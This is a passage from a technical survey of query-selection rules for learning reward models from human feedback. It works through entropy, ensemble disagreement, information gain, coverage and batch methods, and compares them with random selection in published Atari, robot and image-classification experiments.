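| DeepMind Control | Simulated bodies that walk, swing or balance | Joint measurements or stacked camera images | Return, from 0 to 1,000 |
| Meta-World | Robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer | Position measurements or camera images | Success rate |
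| 3D apple world | Collecting apples while avoiding hazards | First-person camera image | Apples collected and safety violations |

Some studies add their own measures. LICORICE, a method for learning from concept labels, reports concept error, which is the mean squared error for numerical features and the share of wrong answers for categorical ones.

Raw scores from different games cannot be meaningfully averaged because their units differ. A game of Pong ends somewhere between −21 and 21, while scores in other Atari games run to tens of thousands, so Pong would barely affect the average. The B-Pref benchmark for learning from comparisons divides each score by the return of a fully informed agent. This puts the scores on a similar scale but creates other problems.

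With negative returns the ratio runs backwards. The policy in Gleave and colleagues' maze that learned from reward labels got −5.47 against −5.19 for the true reward, a ratio of 1.05, which looks like an improvement and is a loss. Wilde and Alonso-Mora turn the fraction upside down in such cases. The ratio also changes with a harmless constant. Suppose an agent collects 10 over 1,000 steps where full information allows 100, for a normalised return of 0.10. Add 1 to the true reward of every step, and the same behaviour scores 1,010/1,100, or 0.92. Subtracting the return of a random agent from both numbers fixes this:

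(J(π̂) − J(π_random)) / (J(π_full) − J(π_random)).

If the random agent collected 0 before the change, it collects 1,000 after it, and the result is 0.10 both times. But the denominator can now be very small. If a random agent gets 10 and a fully informed one gets 12, the denominator is 2, so a lucky run that gets 16 scores 3 and an unlucky run that gets 6 scores −2. A single environment like this can dominate the average.

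The same score can mean different things on different benchmarks. A success rate of 0.8 in Meta-World means that two episodes in ten failed, while a normalised return of 0.8 in DeepMind Control may mean that the robot walked a bit slowly every time. An average across environments also depends on the choice of environments. Suppose two selection rules both reach 0.95 on five easy tasks, but on a sixth task one gets 0.2 and the other 0.8. Their averages differ by only 0.1, although their scores differ by 0.6 on the one task where the choice of queries mattered.

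## The selection rules: sequential, random, coverage, uncertainty and information gain

A selection rule takes the candidate pool, the answers so far and a number k, and returns k candidates to ask the person about. Sequential and random selection ignore what the images show. The other rules rank the candidates by an acquisition function, which may measure how far an image is from those already labelled, how uncertain one model's prediction for it is, or how much several models' predictions differ.

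### Sequential and random selection

In sequential selection, the agent requests a label for each observation as it encounters it, until the budget runs out. This requires neither a pool of candidate observations nor a score for ranking them. At ten frames a second, the rate of Cabi and colleagues' robot, a budget of 500 labels would last 50 seconds, and all the labels would come from two or three episodes of an untrained policy.

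Random selection collects a pool and draws B candidates from it, each with the same probability. A program that cannot store the whole pool can instead accept each arriving frame with a small probability p, which spreads B labels over about B/p frames. LICORICE uses this kind of filter.

A simple model shows how much the spreading is worth. Suppose the rewards of two frames k steps apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, with ρ = 0.98, and we use n labels to estimate the average reward. If the reward has variance σ², the variance of the estimate is

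(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

Independent labels would give σ²/n, so the bracket is the number of correlated labels that equal one independent label. In a long run the k/n term hardly matters, and the geometric series gives

1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 1.98/0.02 = 99.

So 500 consecutive labels carry about as much information on the average as 500/99 ≈ 5 independent ones. (Keeping the k/n term gives 5.6.)

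Now accept each frame with probability p = 0.02. The gap between one accepted frame and the next is g steps with probability p(1 − p)^(g−1), so the correlation between neighbouring labels is

r = Σ p(1 − p)^(g−1) ρ^g = pρ / (1 − (1 − p)ρ) = 0.0196/0.0396 ≈ 0.495.

The gaps are independent, so labels k places apart have a correlation of rᵏ and the same formula applies. The 500 labels are now equivalent to 500 × (1 − r)/(1 + r) ≈ 169 independent ones. They come from about 25,000 frames, or 42 minutes of the robot's time. Taking exactly every 50th frame would raise the equivalent to 233, because it never selects two neighbours by chance. With a pool of a million frames, 500 labels would be equivalent to about 477 independent ones.

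This is only an illustration. Real frames don't have a single correlation, since the background may stay the same for minutes while the gripper loses its hold within one frame. A reward model also has to learn more than an average, and it may need a few consecutive frames from around the moment a mug reaches the coaster.

Random selection reproduces any imbalance in the pool. If the agent spends 90% of its time facing a wall, about 90% of the queries will show the wall. Drawing an episode first and then a frame from it at least keeps one long episode from using up the query budget. But a random sample can be used to estimate the model's error on the pool, which is difficult with a sample selected by score.

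### Coverage

Coverage rules pick images that differ from the ones already labelled. Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of difference, because a slight camera movement changes nearly every pixel while a door that opens in the distance changes only a few. The rules therefore compare features φ(o), the output of an encoder. The best-known rule is greedy k-centre selection, also called core-set selection:

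1. For each candidate, compute the distance to the nearest labelled image, d(o) = min ‖φ(o) − φ(l)‖ over all labelled images l.
2. Select the candidate with the largest d(o).
3. Count it as labelled, and repeat until there are k queries.

The aim is to minimize the largest remaining distance. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but the greedy steps always end with a largest distance at most twice the smallest possible. Suppose the features are single numbers, the pool is 0, 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10, and 0 is labeled. The rule picks 10, then 5, then 2.

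This procedure doesn't use the person's answers, so it can run before there is a reward model and pick a whole batch at once. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a difference that affects the reward from one that doesn't. It also picks outliers first, such as a frame with a camera glitch. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) describes two newer rules that avoid outliers by choosing typical images. TypiClust groups the features into clusters and takes a typical image from each, starting with large clusters that have few labels. ProbCover picks the images that have the most other images close by.

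When each query compares two segments, a coverage rule needs a distance between pairs of segments. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses such a distance for greedy k-centre selection, but the method did not improve on random selection in the paper's test.

### Entropy of one model

Uncertainty sampling, which Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale, asks about the candidates on which the current model is least confident. The usual score is the entropy of the predicted answer,

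H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the probability of answer c. A yes/no prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and one of 0.9 has 0.47 bits.

Two other scores use the same probabilities. Least confidence is one minus the largest probability. Margin sampling selects the candidates with the smallest gap between the two largest probabilities. All three scores produce the same ranking when there are two possible answers, but they can differ when there are three. For example, margin sampling ranks a prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0) above one of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), while entropy and least confidence rank the second higher.

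None of these scores works for a network that outputs only a single number, such as a predicted reward, because one number has no entropy. The network would also have to output a spread.

For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.5 when the two segments have equal predicted returns, so selecting by entropy favors these pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that they are also the hardest for a person to answer. If the predictions are right, the person can only choose at random.

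### Disagreement between models

An ensemble of M models gives M predictions for each candidate. The most common way to use them for comparisons takes two steps, which *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) states compactly: sample segments uniformly from the stored experience, then ask about the pairs with the largest variance

V = (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²,

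where p_m is the preference probability from model m and p̄ is the average over the models. The first step matters because a store of 10,000 segments contains almost 50 million pairs, far too many to score.

For reward labels, the predicted rewards r_m(o) replace the probabilities. This would be a mistake for models trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Two models that differ only by a constant would seem to disagree about every image.

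When the answers are categories, a simpler score is the variation ratio,

v = 1 − (votes for the most common category)/M,

where each model votes for its most likely category. If five models see the door as open, open, closed, open and ajar, then v = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A vote discards the model's confidence, so 51% counts as much as 99%. Ties are also common, because five models and two categories allow only three values of v.

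### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of a query is

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m),

the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the predictions. The literature on image classification calls it BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Here are the scores for four pairs of clips and three models.

| Pair | Predictions | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Variance | Information gain |
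| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 | 0.646 | 0.107 | 0.354 |
| C | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| D | 0.01, 0.01, 0.15 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.004 | 0.057 |

The entropy of the mean prediction does not distinguish pairs A and B, but the information gain does. In pair A, every model gives each option a 50% chance of being preferred. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels do not reduce. In pair B, the models' predictions conflict because of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

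The 0.354 bits follow from Bayes' rule. Before the question, each model has a probability of 1/3 of being the right one, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If the person prefers the first clip in pair B, the probabilities become proportional to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. The remaining uncertainty is 1.231 bits, so the answer removes 0.354 bits. The opposite answer removes the same amount. For pair A, either answer leaves all three models at 1/3.

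Some systems average the entropies of the ensemble members' predictions and ask about the pairs with the highest average. This favors pairs on which each member is unsure over pairs on which the members confidently disagree, so it is a poor measure of disagreement. Kaufmann and colleagues warn against it for that reason in their survey.

Variance and information gain both rank pair B first, but they order C and D differently. Information gain gives more weight to disagreement when the predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1. In pair D, two models assign almost no probability to a preference for the first clip, while the third assigns 15%, so that answer would be strong evidence against the first two models.

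When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the same formula works without an ensemble. Biyik and colleagues draw 1,000 weight vectors from the probability distribution over the weights given the answers so far, and average over them. The formula measures information about all the weights, including ones that don't affect what the agent does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues treat this as a flaw in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Rules that correct it are described later.

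### Choosing a batch

A system that asks one question at a time has to refit the model and rescore the pool after every answer, while the person waits. Most systems therefore select a batch of queries before getting any answers, which also lets several people answer at once.

Taking the k highest-scoring queries tends to fill the batch with near-copies of one clip, because each query is scored as if it were the only one. Once we have an answer about one copy, we learn less from an answer about the next.

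In the three-model example, asking about pair B twice gives 0.57 bits in total, less than the 0.71 bits from doubling its individual score, if the person judges afresh each time. If the person repeats the first answer, the second adds no information. A different pair with predictions of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 has the same individual score as pair B, but asking about both pairs once gives 0.67 bits in total.

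The ideal rule would maximise the joint information of the batch. Choosing 10 queries from 200 this way would require checking about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations, so Biyik and colleagues propose several approximations. All start from the 200 queries with the highest individual information gain. Each query is a point ψ, the difference between the features of its two clips.

- Medoid selection groups the 200 points into k clusters and takes the most central query of each. A variant uses only points on the outer boundary of the set.
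- Successive elimination finds the two closest queries, removes the one with less information, and repeats this until k are left.
- A determinantal point process gives each possible batch a probability that rises with the scores of its queries and falls with their similarity.

For a batch of two queries with scores q₁ and q₂, the determinantal point process in its simplest setting gives a probability proportional to

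q₁² q₂² (1 − S²), with S = exp(−‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖² / 2σ²).

Here σ sets how close two queries must be to count as similar. Identical queries have a similarity of S = 1, so they are never chosen together. Two queries that both score 0.35 but have a similarity of 0.95 are about one-fifth as likely to be chosen together as a pair that scores 0.35 and 0.25 with a similarity of 0.1. In practice, Biyik and colleagues add queries greedily, each time taking the one that raises this product most.

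Other remedies need less computation. *B-Pref* includes a rule that keeps the most uncertain pairs, then applies k-centre selection to them. BADGE, a rule for classifiers, represents each image by the gradient it would produce in the network's last layer if the model's best guess were the label. These gradients are long when the model is unsure and point in different directions for different kinds of image, so sampling gradients that are far apart favours images that are both uncertain and varied.

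A selection rule can also add noise to the scores. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026) adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each score before taking the top k. This is equivalent to drawing queries one by one, without replacement, with probability proportional to the score raised to a power β. At β = 1, a candidate with twice the score is twice as likely to be drawn first, while at β = 100 the draw nearly always follows the ranking. β rises from 1 to 100 over the rounds, so early batches are varied and later ones concentrate on hard cases.

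A batch chosen only for diversity includes questions whose answers the model can already predict, and even a good batch uses labels less efficiently than asking one question at a time.

### The cold start

Before the first answers arrive, the members of an ensemble disagree only because their initial weights differ, so scores based on that disagreement have nothing to do with the task. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026), a study of medical image classification, follows the usual practice of giving every rule that needs a trained model a random first batch. Coverage rules can start immediately if they use a pretrained encoder.

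Random selection may be good enough for the first batch of queries. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which choosing the starting labels at random did as well as more elaborate methods.

Reinforcement learning has a second cold start because the initial pool of clips, like the initial model, is poor. An untrained agent twitches in place, and no selection rule can find an informative clip if the pool has none. PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues use for most of their *B-Pref* experiments, therefore first trains the agent without any reward to visit as many different states as possible. The person starts answering queries once the pool contains varied behaviour.

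### Getting uncertainty out of an image network

An ordinary network gives one prediction per image, but the disagreement scores above require several predictions or some other estimate of how far off the prediction could be.

Ensembles are the most direct solution. The program trains M networks from different initial weights, sometimes on different resamples of the labels. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much compute as one. Sharing one encoder between them avoids most of the extra compute, but their predictions can then differ only because they use the encoder's features differently.

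Dropout and the Laplace approximation both get several predictions from one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. If it stays on afterwards, each pass over the same image gives a slightly different prediction, so twenty passes can replace twenty models in the formulas above. A Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and draws alternative weights from it.

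A Bayesian last layer treats only the final layer as uncertain. The predicted reward is w · φ(o), and w has a Gaussian distribution whose covariance after training is

Σ = (I/τ² + ΦᵀΦ/s²)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix, τ² is the variance of each weight before any labels, s² is the variance of the noise in the answers, and each row of Φ contains the features of one labelled image. The uncertainty of the prediction for a new image o is φ(o)ᵀ Σ φ(o). Let τ² and s² be 1, and suppose there are 99 labelled images, all with features (1, 0). Then another image with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.01, and an image with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

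The answers themselves do not appear in Σ. With fixed features, the rule is thus a more refined form of coverage: it measures which directions in feature space lack labels. (For yes/no answers and comparisons the formula is only approximate, and the answers enter through the predicted probabilities.)

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score for robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. The score is near 0 when an observation's features are close to those in the training demonstrations, and rises toward 1 as they get farther away. Selecting new demonstrations by this score worked about as well as selecting them by the disagreement between two separately trained policies, and scoring was up to about 50 times faster. This suggests that an ensemble may be unnecessary, although an ensemble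 of two is a fairly weak baseline.

### Why these scores can fail on images

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share, such as learning "yellow" instead of "key". Such mistakes can easily arise because ensemble members usually have the same architecture and train on the same answers, often with the same pretrained encoder, and gradient descent tends to find the easiest feature first. Keller and colleagues cite several studies in which ensemble members converged to similar functions.

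Random selection picks the pairs that would expose such a mistake about as often as they occur in the pool. If they make up 1% of the pool, 500 random queries contain about five of them, and the chance of missing them all is 0.7%. A rule based on disagreement may never select one. This seems a good reason to choose some queries at random, even when the score works well on average.

The opposite problem is an image that looks new for reasons unrelated to the task. In the last-layer example, suppose the second feature represents a new wallpaper. The image (1, 1) then shows the familiar scene with that wallpaper, and its uncertainty is 1.01, about a hundred times that of the familiar scene. The high score is defensible because the labels have not shown that wallpaper is irrelevant, and one answer about this image halves the uncertainty. But a robot that moves between rooms or works near a television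 keeps encountering new backgrounds, and each one can lead to more queries.

An encoder that ignores backgrounds would solve this. If it ignores too much, however, it gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, and the uncertainty about them disappears. This failure is called feature collapse. The encoder should keep exactly the differences that matter for the reward, but the person's answers were supposed to help teach which differences those are. Keller and colleagues compute a separate score for each kind of input, so their method can show that the camera image is unfamiliar and the instruction is not. It can't show whether the unfamiliar part of the image matters, and they note that unfamiliarity does not imply failure.

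### Evidence from image classification

Researchers have compared these rules with random selection far more often on image classification than on reward learning. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) found that the published gains over random selection depended on a narrow combination of experimental conditions. With a well-tuned, properly regularised network, every rule performed better, including random selection, and the differences between them became negligible.

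*An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (2022) measured the gains on standard collections of labelled photographs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in per cent, relative to ordinary training on randomly chosen labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain, with dropout | +1.5 | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| Core-set | +1.0 | +2.1 | +0.6 |
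| Least confidence | +2.0 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Random labels, training also on unlabelled images | +4.6 | +8.0 | +7.6 |
| Selected labels, training also on unlabelled images | +5.8 | +8.1 | +7.7 |

Using the unlabelled images in training helped much more than choosing which ones to label. When the network was trained this way, selection added little except on CIFAR-10. A reward learner also has a huge supply of unlabelled images, so a good encoder may help more than a good acquisition function.

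The newer studies are inconclusive. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) reports that no method decisively beat plain entropy and that some did not consistently beat random selection. In *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026), random selection ranked seventh or eighth of nine rules in each of three tests on CIFAR images, while information gain ranked first, second and third. That study ranks rules by how often they win, so a rule that is slightly better nearly every time ranks high. Small but fairly regular gains would explain both results.

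The rule that looks best in theory is not clearly the best in practice. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10, starting from 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Ensembles clearly beat a single network with margin sampling. But an ensemble trained on randomly chosen images matched that single network, so most of the advantage came from better predictions rather than better choices of which images to label. Two single-network methods, including a Bayesian last layer, came close to the ensembles.

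Scores that measure total uncertainty, like the entropy of the mean, also did at least as well as scores that try to isolate the epistemic part. This seems to contradict the example of pairs A and B. Hofman and colleagues suggest that a selection rule can only be as good as its estimate of uncertainty, and that CIFAR-10 contains few truly ambiguous images. In reward learning, the two clips in a pair are often about equally good, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty may matter more there.

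Part of the disagreement between studies is noise. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) ran margin sampling 100 times on one non-image dataset. Margin sampling beat random selection on average, but averages of only three or five runs sometimes fell below random. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites results for random selection that differed by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings, much more than most of the gains in the table. It also says that selection rules tend to do no better than random selection with a cold start, large batches, or a shift in the kind of data. The reward-learning loop can easily have all three.

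Photograph collections like CIFAR favour random selection because their categories are already balanced and they contain few near-duplicates. An agent's camera images are probably more like three-dimensional medical scans, where most of the volume is background and neighbouring regions look alike. Lüth and colleagues compared rules in 24 settings with such scans. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, the final averages were 62 for plain random selection, 65 for information gain and 73 for their own method. Their method combines entropy with the noise described above and gives each predicted category an equal share of queries.

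However, they also tried a better kind of random selection, which takes up to two thirds of its samples from around the structures of interest. On average, only their own method beat it, and none of the standard uncertainty rules did. For a robot, the equivalent would be to sample randomly from the frames in which the gripper is near the mug. An acquisition function may therefore beat uniform random selection just by avoiding irrelevant frames, such as pictures of the wall.

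## Experiments that compare uncertainty-based with random selection

While testing a selection rule on photographs requires training one network per run, testing it in reward learning usually requires training an agent as well. Reward-learning tests take a lot of resources, so most are small and nearly all use a simulated teacher. In most of them, the reward model receives measurements of the robot's body, such as joint angles, instead of images.

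### Disagreement on Atari games and simulated robots

In an early test from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained reward models for seven Atari games on stacks of four 84-by-84-pixel frames. They covered the score display with a black rectangle so that the networks couldn't get the reward from it. Three networks, each trained on its own resample of the teacher's answers, predicted which clip of a pair the teacher would prefer. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and asked the teacher about the 10% with the largest variance between the networks' predictions.

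To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. One version kept the three networks but picked its queries at random. Another trained a single network and also picked at random. Comparing the full system with the first version shows the effect of query selection, and comparing the two random versions shows the effect of the extra networks. On Atari, each version got 5,500 answers from a simulated teacher and ran three times per game. On the simulated robots, where the inputs were body measurements, each version got 700 answers and ran five times.

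Selecting queries by disagreement had no consistent advantage over random selection. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to score each query by the expected value of the information in its answer, but left that to later work.

They also thought that reducing the number of answers further would soon bring little benefit. Five thousand answers took about five hours of work, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one training run cost about $25. Halving the number of answers would therefore have saved less than the computing cost of one run. The result would be very different if the answers had to come from highly paid experts, such as surgeons.

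### When to ask

The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. In one version, all the questions came at the beginning and were about the behaviour of an untrained agent. This version did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing and very few of winning.

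The full Atari system made 500 queries at the start and spread the rest over training, at a rate that had halved after five million frames. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared a constant number of queries per session with a decreasing schedule, whose first session was twice as large, and an increasing one, whose first session was half as large. Neither gave a big gain over the constant schedule on most tasks. It seems important to keep making queries throughout training, but tuning their rate seems to matter little.

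The pace of answers is hard to control when they come from real people. On Atari games, agents trained on human answers often did only about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to mistakes and differences between raters, and partly to uneven working hours, because a burst of answers covers only what the agent was doing at the time.

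### Six simulated teachers and six selection rules

A teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher true return is more consistent than any person. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote six teachers, based on a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))), with G = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t.

Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip with H steps. A large β makes the teacher nearly always choose the clip with the higher G, and β = 0 makes it choose at random. If γ is below 1, later steps count more.

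| Teacher | How it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher return |
| Stoc | Uses the formula with β = 1, so it errs more often on close pairs |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their returns are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9 |

For the Myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves, because each is a tenth of the reward the current agent collects, on average, in a clip of that length. If the agent collects a reward of 500 over 1,000 steps, it averages 25 per 50-step clip, so the Equal teacher treats two clips as tied if their total rewards differ by less than 2.5.

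Lee and colleagues compared six rules for selecting queries on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk. The rules were random selection, disagreement among three networks, the entropy of one network, coverage, and two hybrids of uncertainty and coverage. They ran each rule ten times, and each agent got 1,000 or 2,000 answers in ten sessions. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage did not improve on random selection and took longer to compute.

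Coverage may have failed because of its distance measure. The program joined the states in both clips into one long list and took the Euclidean distance between lists. Two clips of the same steady walk can be far apart on this measure if one starts half a stride later, and swapping the two clips in a pair also changes the list. The rule may have used many of its queries on such differences.

With the Equal teacher, the uncertainty rules received more ties than the others, but the agents trained with them still collected more reward. A tie can be informative. If one network gives the first clip a 10% chance of winning and another gives it 90%, a tie shows that both are wrong. On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle, which has to name a winner however small the difference between the clips.

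This is good evidence that uncertainty-based selection can beat random selection, since ten runs per rule is a lot for this field. But it covers one robot, and the inputs were measurements of its body. Lee and colleagues left out images because learning to represent them raises separate problems. Their result therefore doesn't show whether selecting by disagreement still works when a new background or a poor encoder can distort the disagreement.

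### Giving every rule the same pool

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) used recorded behaviour so that early answers could not change the pool of clips available for later queries. The program picks pairs of clips from a fixed recording, trains a reward model on the answers, and labels the whole recording with predicted rewards. A policy then learns from the labelled recording without further trial and error.

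The researchers first checked whether training on each recording produced a better policy with a good reward function than with a useless one. For many recordings, it did not. On a recording of a moderately skilled hopping robot, a policy trained on the true reward got a return of 1,152, and one trained on a constant reward got 1,193. The training algorithm stays close to the recorded actions, so it copies decent behaviour whatever the reward is. On five recordings, an uninformative reward worsened performance enough to make the test meaningful.

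The table shows the returns on those five, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Each number is an average of three runs. The ensemble had seven networks, and the dropout version made 30 passes through one network.

| Recording | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
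| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random selection by 15 to 25 points on four recordings and lost by 21 points on the fifth. The paper's discussion states that it won on all five, which contradicts the paper's own results. It won on 14 of all 16 recordings, but four of those wins were by less than 1.5 points, and most of the additional recordings barely depend on the reward.

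These policies were all trained with advantage-weighted regression. When Shin and colleagues repeated part of the test with conservative Q-learning, the ranking changed. In the small maze, ensemble disagreement scored 54.8 and random selection scored 87.0. In the medium maze, they scored 33.1 and 41.1, while ensemble information gain scored 115.4. A selection rule that performs best with one training algorithm can therefore perform poorly with another.

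Selection by uncertainty seems to improve the reward model's accuracy more reliably than it improves the agent. After ten rounds, disagreement gave higher accuracy on unseen pairs than random selection on all six recordings where Shin and colleagues measured it, for example 94.2% against 87.3% for the running robot. On the traffic recording, its accuracy was 88.1% against 84.1%, but its policy was 21 points worse. In the medium maze, dropout disagreement raised accuracy from 68.6% to 79.5% but lowered the return from 71.6 to 52.6.

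### Reward models that learn from images

Several newer systems train reward models on images and select queries by disagreement, without testing whether the selection helps. One is REED, which Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) introduced in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. That paper used body measurements, and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* extended REED to images.

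REED also trains the reward network to predict the features of the next observation from the action and the features of the current observation. This training requires no answers to queries, so it can use everything the agent has stored. The network then uses the same features to predict reward. REED does this training before each round of queries, so the better features also affect the disagreement scores.

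REED produced large gains when there were few answers. With 50 answers on a walking-robot task, Metcalf and colleagues used it to raise PEBBLE's normalised return from 0.21 to 0.66. In the later image experiments, where the reward models received 50-by-50-pixel images, 50 answers with REED gave a normalised return of 0.53 on one task, while 500 answers without it gave 0.36. This is consistent with the finding from image classification that using the unlabelled images well can matter more than choosing which ones to label.

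All of these runs selected queries by disagreement. The REED team chose that rule because it had reliably produced the best policies among the rules compared in *B-Pref*, but that comparison did not include images. Their image results give some reason for caution about applying the rule to images. Returns were lower with images than with body measurements, and on some tasks, including one with a running robot, PEBBLE could not learn a useful reward from images. If the networks' features are that poor, their disagreement is probably also a poor guide to which queries to select.

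### How much each query shows, and how clearly

What a query shows can matter more than which candidate query is selected. When Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames on the simulated robots, performance changed a lot, and they estimate that matching the clip results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. They chose the shortest clips for which viewing time grew in proportion to length.

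*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward model for each of several teachers with conflicting aims. It was tested with two simulated teachers, one that preferred a two-legged robot to run fast and one that preferred it to save energy. Across five runs, selecting the pairs with the highest entropy from a pool ten times the number needed gave a modest but steady gain over random selection. Changing the length of the clips had a larger effect. With 300 queries per teacher, agents trained on shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, and those trained on 50-step clips overtook them.

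Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which clips it contains. Their comparison is somewhat lopsided, because 300 queries showed 600 steps of behaviour with the shortest clips, which had one step, and 30,000 with the 50-step clips. A fiftyfold difference in data was likely to matter. A budget counted in queries also leaves out the extra time a person needs to watch longer clips.

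Another approach is to pick pairs that are easy to tell apart. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, point out that a clip in which the robot hardly moves can have high uncertainty, yet help little with the task and invite wrong answers. Their rule first scores each pair of clips by its motion,

m = 1 / (Σ f₁(p) + Σ f₂(p)),

where the sums run over the gripper positions p in each clip, and f₁ and f₂ are the densities of positions in the two clips. A gripper that stays in one place has a high density there, so m is low. The rule keeps the 30% of pairs with the most motion. From these it picks the pairs whose main directions of motion, v₁ and v₂, have the lowest product v₁ · v₂. (A main direction computed this way is a line without a front or back, so two clips that move the same way can get a product of −1 unless the program fixes the signs.)

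The full SENIOR method reached an average success rate of 97% on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with five runs per task. The method it builds on, which selects queries by disagreement, reached 54%. Much of that gap may come from something other than query selection, because SENIOR also rewards the agent for exploring unfamiliar states near those that the teacher preferred. When Ni and colleagues tested the query selection and the exploration reward separately, each helped.

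The teacher in this experiment was a program that compared true rewards, so no pair was hard for it to judge. The result suggests that clips with clear and different motion are informative, but the experiment doesn't test whether people compare such clips more reliably. It also didn't include random selection. The selection rule would be easy to use with a camera-based reward model, since a robot arm measures its own gripper position. Using it in an Atari game would first require locating the moving objects in the image.

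### Why the results differ

Shin and colleagues tested one explanation, the size of the budget. On the running robot, they gave the reward model 25, 50 or 100 random answers before switching to selection by disagreement. Disagreement beat random selection each time, with the largest advantage at 50. They suggest that 25 answers were too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without active selection. This makes sense, although three runs are weak evidence that the advantage peaks at 50. The right number must also depend on the task, since selection helped with about 15 answers in a maze and with 2,000 on Quadruped.

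The value of selection also depends on the share of useful pairs in the pool. Suppose a perfect rule picks 100 queries from 1,000 candidate pairs. If 2% of the pairs are useful, it finds all 20, while random selection finds 2 on average. This tenfold advantage shrinks once more than 10% of the pairs are useful, and at 80% the perfect rule finds 100 useful pairs to random selection's 80. LEMUR draws its queries from behaviour that the agent collected while trying to visit varied states, which probably makes the share of useful pairs high and may explain the modest gain. The share is likely to be lower for camera images of a robot arm, because so many frames look alike.

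A small test with real people suggests that the pool is only part of the explanation. Six people each answered 100 randomly chosen questions about the medium maze, and each rule then picked 15 of the answered questions for training. The average return was 119.8 with random selection and 117.3 with disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Shin and colleagues attribute disagreement's lack of advantage to the small pool. But when they merged all 600 answers, which left 40 candidates for every query, the returns were still nearly equal, at 122.5 and 122.6. Both are about 87 on the scale of the table above. With the simulated teacher, disagreement had scored almost the same, but random selection had scored only 72. Disagreement's advantage in the simulated test may therefore be partly due to bad luck for random selection.

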